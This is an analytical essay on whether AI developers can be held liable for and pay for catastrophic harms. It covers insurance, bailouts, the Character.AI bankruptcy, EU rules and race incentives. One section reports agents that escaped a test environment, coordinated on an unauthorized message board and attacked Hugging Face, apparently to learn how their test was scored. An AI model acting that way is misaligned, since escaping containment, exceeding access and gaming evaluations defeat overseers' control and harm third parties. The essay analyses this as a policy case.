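On October 26, 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that US law requires for this, has to tell investors what might go wrong. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the filing also warns that one insurer, or the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or the expertise to cover the harm. Insurers might therefore be unable to pay for such a loss or to price it.

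Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly so that investors cannot later sue them for hiding one. So the warning is no evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence that insurance is scarce, because the company knows what its insurers have offered and other reports describe the same shortage.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, a loss far short of catastrophe. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay other parties' losses. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that the company has $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance.

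### Expecting a rescue

If neither the company nor its insurers can pay, the government may. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that states often back nuclear insurance as a last resort. Trout calls it "charity hazard" when expecting such help leads to less care.

A government can rescue a nuclear operator even where the law promises no rescue, as Japan did after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Japanese law set no limit on an operator's liability but required only ¥120 billion of cover per site, then about $1.5 billion. By 2016, the government put the total cost of the accident at ¥21.5 trillion, or about $190 billion, including dismantling the plant. The plant's owner, Tepco, could not pay. The government gave it money to compensate victims, took a controlling stake in 2012, and made other nuclear companies contribute. Tepco's existing shareholders lost most, but not all,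 of their investment.

The effect of an expected rescue on behaviour is easiest to study in banking. A dispute with the European Commission led to a 2001 agreement to remove state guarantees from German savings banks. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (2014), found that the savings banks then stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers. These guarantees had been written into law, so merely hoping for a rescue may have a weaker effect.

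In November 2025, Sacks, then at the White House, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because rivals would replace any developer that failed. He was talking about companies that could not pay for their data centres. After a disaster, thousands of victims would also seek compensation, and a government that depended on the failed company's models might want to keep it running.

Suppose the company with $30 billion can spend $100 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $200 billion disaster by half a percentage point. As in the earlier example, this prevents $1 billion of expected harm but saves a strictly liable company only $150 million. That is more than the precaution costs, so the company takes it. If the company expects an even chance that the government will pay the victims and let the owners keep their business, the saving falls to $75 million and the company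 skips the precaution.

### Charging for the rescue in advance

A fee could restore the incentive. Let *x* be what the company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of disaster, *h* the harm, and *a* the amount the company expects to lose itself once it has allowed for a rescue. If the government charges in advance for the part it expects to pay, the company's total cost is

*x* + *p*(*x*)*a* + *p*(*x*)(*h* − *a*) = *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

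which is the cost to society. The amount *a* drops out, so the company takes the right care however likely it thinks a rescue is. In the example, the precaution would lower the fair fee by $925 million and the company's own expected loss by $75 million, which adds up to the full $1 billion.

This works only if the fee falls when the company takes more care, but the fee does not have to be exact. If officials noticed only a tenth of the reduction in risk, the fee would fall by $92.5 million. The company would then save $167.5 million in total, so it would still buy the precaution. With a flat fee, it would save only $75 million. A flat fee could discourage companies from entering the business, but it would not make those already in it more careful.

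Governments have often charged flat fees or nothing for covering catastrophic losses. The original Price-Anderson fee was $30 a year for each megawatt of heat a reactor could produce, or $90,000 for a large reactor with $500 million of government cover. American banks all paid the same rate for deposit insurance until 1993, and from 1996 to 2006 most paid nothing because the insurance fund had reached its legal target. The US terrorism insurance programme collects no fee beforehand and recovers part of its costs afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies. Britain's equivalent, Pool Re, by contrast, has charged premiums since 1993, built up a fund of several billion pounds and paid the Treasury for its guarantee.

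Tran asks why the public should stand behind a private technology that does not clearly benefit everyone. A fee partly answers this objection because it would pay taxpayers for the risk they bear. But the government would have to estimate the chance of disaster, and nuclear experts still disagree widely about that chance. If the true chance for the company with $30 billion were 1 percent, and the chance of rescue were still even, the fair fee would be $1.85 billion. An agency that put the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent would charge only $185 million, and the public would provide the other $1.665 billion as a hidden subsidy.

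## Can AI developers be held liable in time, and can they pay?

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters and celebrities. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, while facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including suicides. It is much smaller than the developers that might cause a catastrophe, but its history shows how quickly the money to pay a claim can disappear.

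### The Character Technologies bankruptcy

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of the app's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, and other families later sued too.

Most of the money left Character.AI between his death and her lawsuit. In August 2024, Google licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas. About 30 employees went with them, according to Contrary Research's *Character.AI*. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid about $2.7 billion, which bought out the investors and paid Shazeer hundreds of millions of dollars for his shares.

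| Date | Money in the company |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Investors value it at $1 billion |
| August 2024 | Google pays about $2.7 billion, much of it to shareholders |
| January 2025 | About $100 million in cash |
| October 2026 | $50 million to $100 million in assets and more than $50 million in debts |
| December 2026 | Winning bids of just over $52 million |

The January 2025 figure comes from TBPN Digest's *Character AI's Dark Side* (2025). The October assets come from CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and the debts from Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

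The usual four-year deadline for creditors to challenge the 2024 payments had not passed when Character Technologies filed. But the shareholders could argue that the money came from Google, and that the company still had a large cash reserve before Garcia sued.

Early in 2026, five families, including Garcia's, agreed to settle with the company and Google on undisclosed terms. State governments still have claims. The Kentucky Attorney General, for example, alleges that the app encourages suicide and self-injury. Bankruptcy pauses most private suits against a company. States can usually keep seeking court orders about its conduct, but they have to seek payment alongside its other creditors.

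Two buyers won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction on December 1. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists a bid of more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration" for the app, and a $20 million bid from Disney for a licence and some other assets. The first bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale because of children's private chats. The company responds that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer. A judge is due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8.

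According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims. The new owner would get the app without the lawsuits, and claimants would share the proceeds of the sale. Suppose the two buyers pay about $45 million and the bankruptcy costs $10 million. If the company owed $50 million to existing creditors and $100 million to injured users, and all ranked equally, each would get about 23 cents on the dollar. Secured lenders would be paid first, which would reduce that figure, while insurance or leftover cash would increase it.

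People who have not yet discovered an injury may keep more rights. General Motors sold its business to a new company in the same way in 2009. In 2016, a federal appeals court let drivers sue the new company over faulty ignition switches because the old company had known of the fault but had not told them about the sale. Injured users of Character.AI may also be able to sue Google, which can pay.

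Character.AI's case shows that an AI company can lose its main assets without a formal spin-off. Its staff can take jobs elsewhere, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. The case does not prove that lawsuits ruined Character.AI. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, but Law360 reports that the company blamed high development costs. Nor does the case show that a lack of money made the company careless, since investors valued it at $1 billion while Setzer was using the app.

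### Could the largest developers pay?

In his 2025 article, Trout asked whether leading developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion. He chose that sum because it is about the most insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, with yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions, could easily pay. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, with yearly revenues of about $30 million and $100 million, would go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not have the cash, but both might have raised it if investors did not panic.

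Trout thought xAI could probably pay too, partly because Elon Musk was worth about $374 billion. Limited liability weakens that argument because a court normally could not make Musk rescue the company, though he could choose to.

The two companies in the middle have since become much richer. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion in Trout's figures, and OpenAI expected $13 billion for 2025. In *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd (2026) puts their combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, though some of it depended on later conditions. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, on Mowshowitz's reading of its filing. Either company could now probably survive a $20 billion judgment.

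A $200 billion loss would be harder to pay for. The four largest companies could probably do it over several years by borrowing and selling shares, much as BP sold assets to pay for its oil spill. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover about two-thirds of the loss. But Anthropic needs that money for computing power, and in a bankruptcy the victims would share what was left with suppliers and lenders.

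Investors might supply the rest, but only if the company was worth more than it owed. A developer worth $250 billion before subtracting the claim could raise $200 billion by selling investors most of the company. If the disaster drove away customers and cut that value to $150 billion, investors would not provide the money. A disaster that creates a large claim is therefore also likely to reduce the developer's ability to pay it.

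Greater wealth does change the example in which an early release gains the company $2 billion and raises the chance of a $200 billion disaster by 2 percentage points.

| What the company allows for | Expected cost with $30 billion | Expected cost with $131 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and immediate liability | $0.6 billion | $2.62 billion |
| An even chance of escaping liability | $0.3 billion | $1.31 billion |
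| Also payment eight years later | $0.14 billion | $0.61 billion |

The richer company holds the model back if it is sure to pay at once, because $2.62 billion is more than it would gain from release. It releases the model if it has an even chance of escaping liability. For a company this rich, delay and doubts about proof matter more than a shortage of assets.

Trout also concluded that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem, which surprised him because he and Weil had both treated it as central. He doubts that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or Musk would behave much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. This is an appeal to intuition. Also, a test set at the limit of private insurance cannot show that developers could pay for a loss ten times as large. But he is right that the standard model counts only a company's current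 assets and leaves out future profits and the wish to win a race.

### What a victim has to prove

A developer's duty, its carelessness (or a product defect) and causation are all harder to prove when the harm also depends on what a customer or criminal did with the model.

Courts do not usually hold one party liable for another's crime, but they are more willing to when a company's own conduct made the crime more likely and the company could have foreseen it. Even then, negligence law often excludes purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak emptied a nearby neighbourhood, because the leak had not damaged their property. An AI-assisted attack that shut down payment systems for a week could cost shops billions, and many of them might have no claim.

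Carelessness and defects may be easier to prove because developers have said so much about the dangers. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that no other industry has documented its own foreseeable risks so publicly. A company's warnings can help show that it foresaw the harm, and may support punitive damages if it released the product anyway. Developers' lawyers will reply that warning people and working on safeguards shows that a company took care. VandeHei and Allen also expect company lawyers to discourage frank statements, which would make the public less safe. DuPont's lawyer gave similar advice about written records.

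In May 2025, in an early ruling on product defects, a federal judge in Florida let Garcia's claims go ahead, treating the app as a product where her claims concerned its design. The judge also allowed claims against Google as the supplier of a component. Because the parties settled, no appeals court has reviewed either point.

A claim can fail because the victim cannot prove causation, even if the developer was plainly careless. Suppose that terrorists had a 10 percent chance of building a weapon without a model's help and a 15 percent chance with it. If they succeed, the chance that the help made the difference is 5 ÷ 15, or one in three. A victim normally has to show that the help more likely than not made the difference, so the developer pays nothing, although its model accounts for a third of the expected harm. If the model had raised the chance of success to 25 percent, the figure would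 be 15 ÷ 25, or 60 percent, and the developer might owe full damages. A developer whose model less than doubles the danger therefore faces little risk of liability from this kind of claim, however large the danger is.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule that plaintiffs must identify which company harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES could not tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them collect from the manufacturers according to market share. That worked because the pills were essentially identical, whereas one AI model may have far better safeguards than another.

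A victim who proves what caused the harm may still collect only part of the loss. Florida and several other states generally limit each defendant's liability to its share of the fault. If a jury assigns 80 percent of the fault to a bankrupt start-up that can pay nothing and 20 percent to the developer whose model it used, the victim collects only 20 percent of the damages.

### California's case against OpenAI

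Some of these difficulties disappear when the developer itself was running the model. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

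California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and, in the preceding weeks, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the break-in only days later, when Hugging Face reported it. The state also accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 such incidents.

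In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, and to stronger safeguards. According to Xinhua, OpenAI also said the incident had not affected customer data or its services. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets.

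OpenAI ran the agents, so the state does not have to separate the roles of a developer, a customer and a criminal. The state relies on a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance, which bars interference with rights that a whole community shares. OpenAI may argue that an attack on one company, with little lasting damage, did not interfere with any such right.

The total penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can also count individual misleading statements. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh. Those penalties were based on a count of the company's communications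 with doctors and patients.

The state also asks for OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations. Taking away profits has an advantage over damages, because a company can usually afford to return what it gained. But the threat of losing profits deters little unless the loss is close to certain. A company that gains $2 billion and has a 50% chance of having to return it still keeps $1 billion on average. It would also be difficult to calculate how much OpenAI earned from one experiment.

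A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than either sum. The state can ask for one before a catastrophe happens, and a judge can grant a temporary order before trial. Such an order would not compensate victims, but it comes closer than any other use of litigation to controlling conduct in advance.

Other cases will test different theories of liability. A nonprofit had already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. At least eight states are suing over harm to ChatGPT's users. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida's complaint, filed in June, names Altman personally and includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier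 Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. If the claims against Altman survive, the case could show whether a court will make an AI executive pay as well as the company.

### What changes in Europe on December 9

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Models already on sale by then stay under the old rules unless a company changes them substantially. The directive covers both cloud-based AI systems and installed software, but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

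A victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive helps in several ways:

- A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can benefit from a presumption. The company can then try to rebut it.
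- A criminal's involvement does not reduce the company's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed.
- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect all of it from any of them.

The directive also removes countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. Victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Their rights normally end ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A DuPont manager facing the 25-year limit would have had more to fear than one in an American state with a ten-year cut-off.

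The directive would help victims of a large cyberattack much less. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Businesses such as Hugging Face cannot use it, and neither can anyone who has lost only money.

The directive also contains a defence that bears directly on Weil's complaint about negligence. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although countries may remove this defence in some cases. A developer that ran every known test and still missed a dangerous tendency might therefore owe nothing. The directive also doesn't require companies to carry insurance, so a victim with an excellent case can still find that the company has no money to pay.

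### Lawsuits and the pace of AI

Garcia's case was quick by the standards of large claims.

| Case | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Death in February 2024 | Agreement to settle in January 2026 | 2 years |
| Deepwater Horizon | Explosion in April 2010 | Main settlement with governments approved in April 2016 | 6 years |
| Exxon Valdez | Oil spill in March 1989 | Supreme Court ruling on punitive damages in June 2008 | 19 years |
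| California lead paint | Lawsuit in 2000 | Settlement in 2019 | 19 years |

These dates are for final or main outcomes, but some money, such as that from BP's claims fund, arrived much sooner. Companies pay quickly when the cause is obvious and governments press them. When they dispute the cause or the law, as the paint makers did in a public nuisance case much like California's new one, victims can wait a generation.

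Forecast timelines for AI progress are far shorter than that. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in November 2026, presents a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that is right, a lawsuit over a model released today would probably end after such AI arrives, even if it moved as fast as Garcia's.

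A developer who believes this has another reason to ignore a distant judgment. By the time it comes, the company may be so rich that it hardly notices the payment, or a catastrophe may have left no court to enforce it. If the company thinks there is an even chance that one or the other will happen within eight years, and gives the payment no weight in those cases, the $0.61 billion in the last row of the earlier table falls to about $0.31 billion.

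People who expect slower progress will give this argument less weight. A company that thinks money will soon stop mattering also has less reason to pursue profits now, though it may still have a strong reason to try to be first.

### The race for first place

Trout thinks the race between developers distorts safety decisions more than a lack of assets does. AI developers' leaders say very capable AI will determine humanity's future. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for example, expects a change about ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution. People who believe this will accept large risks to avoid coming second. A start-up that loses money also needs to keep growing to attract investors, so falling behind threatens it more immediately than a rare disaster does.

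Suppose first place is worth $500 billion to a company and early release raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. The expected gain is then $25 billion instead of $2 billion. With the same 2 percent added risk of disaster, liability would have to cost the company more than $1.25 trillion ($25 billion ÷ 0.02) to deter early release. Society gains much less than the company does, because most of the $25 billion is money that competitors would otherwise have expected to win. Inability to pay then matters again, even for companies that could easily pass Trout's test. No developer could be sure of paying $1.25 trillion, and full compensation for a $200 billion disaster would not change the decision.

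Trout offers suggestive evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks. He cites reports that leading firms rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them after release, and notes that OpenAI closed its team for controlling superhuman AI. In a survey of AI researchers, 70 percent wanted society to give safety research more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. But wording can affect answers for other reasons, and researchers' opinions don't measure what companies spend. The reports, which date from 2025 or earlier, fit his argument but don't show whether companies acted this way because they were racing each other, were overconfident, or disagreed about the danger.

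The best reply is that companies can lose money before a court rules against them. BP's shares lost more than half their value within about ten weeks of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Johnson & Johnson's fell 10 percent in one day in December 2018, after Reuters reported that the company had known for decades of asbestos in its talc. The drop erased about $40 billion in market value, more than three times what the company later set aside for the claims. Lenders can also demand higher interest, which would hurt developers that borrow to build data centres, and customers can leave.

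Two companies' actions partly support this reply. Character Technologies stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots about a year after Garcia sued, before any court had found it liable. OpenAI tightened its test environments within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and before California sued. Bad publicity and the threat of litigation can evidently change a company's behaviour faster than a judgment can.

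All of these reactions came after the harm was public. Investors did not mark down DuPont's shares in 1984, because they did not know what its managers knew. Even well-informed investors lower a share price only by what they expect shareholders to lose. If a risky release adds $4 billion to society's expected harm but $0.61 billion to the company's expected payments, the price falls by about $0.61 billion, plus any expected loss of business. A share price can therefore make managers feel the effect of future payments today, but it leaves out any harm the company will never have to pay for. If investors think the release improves the company's chance of winning the race, the price may rise.
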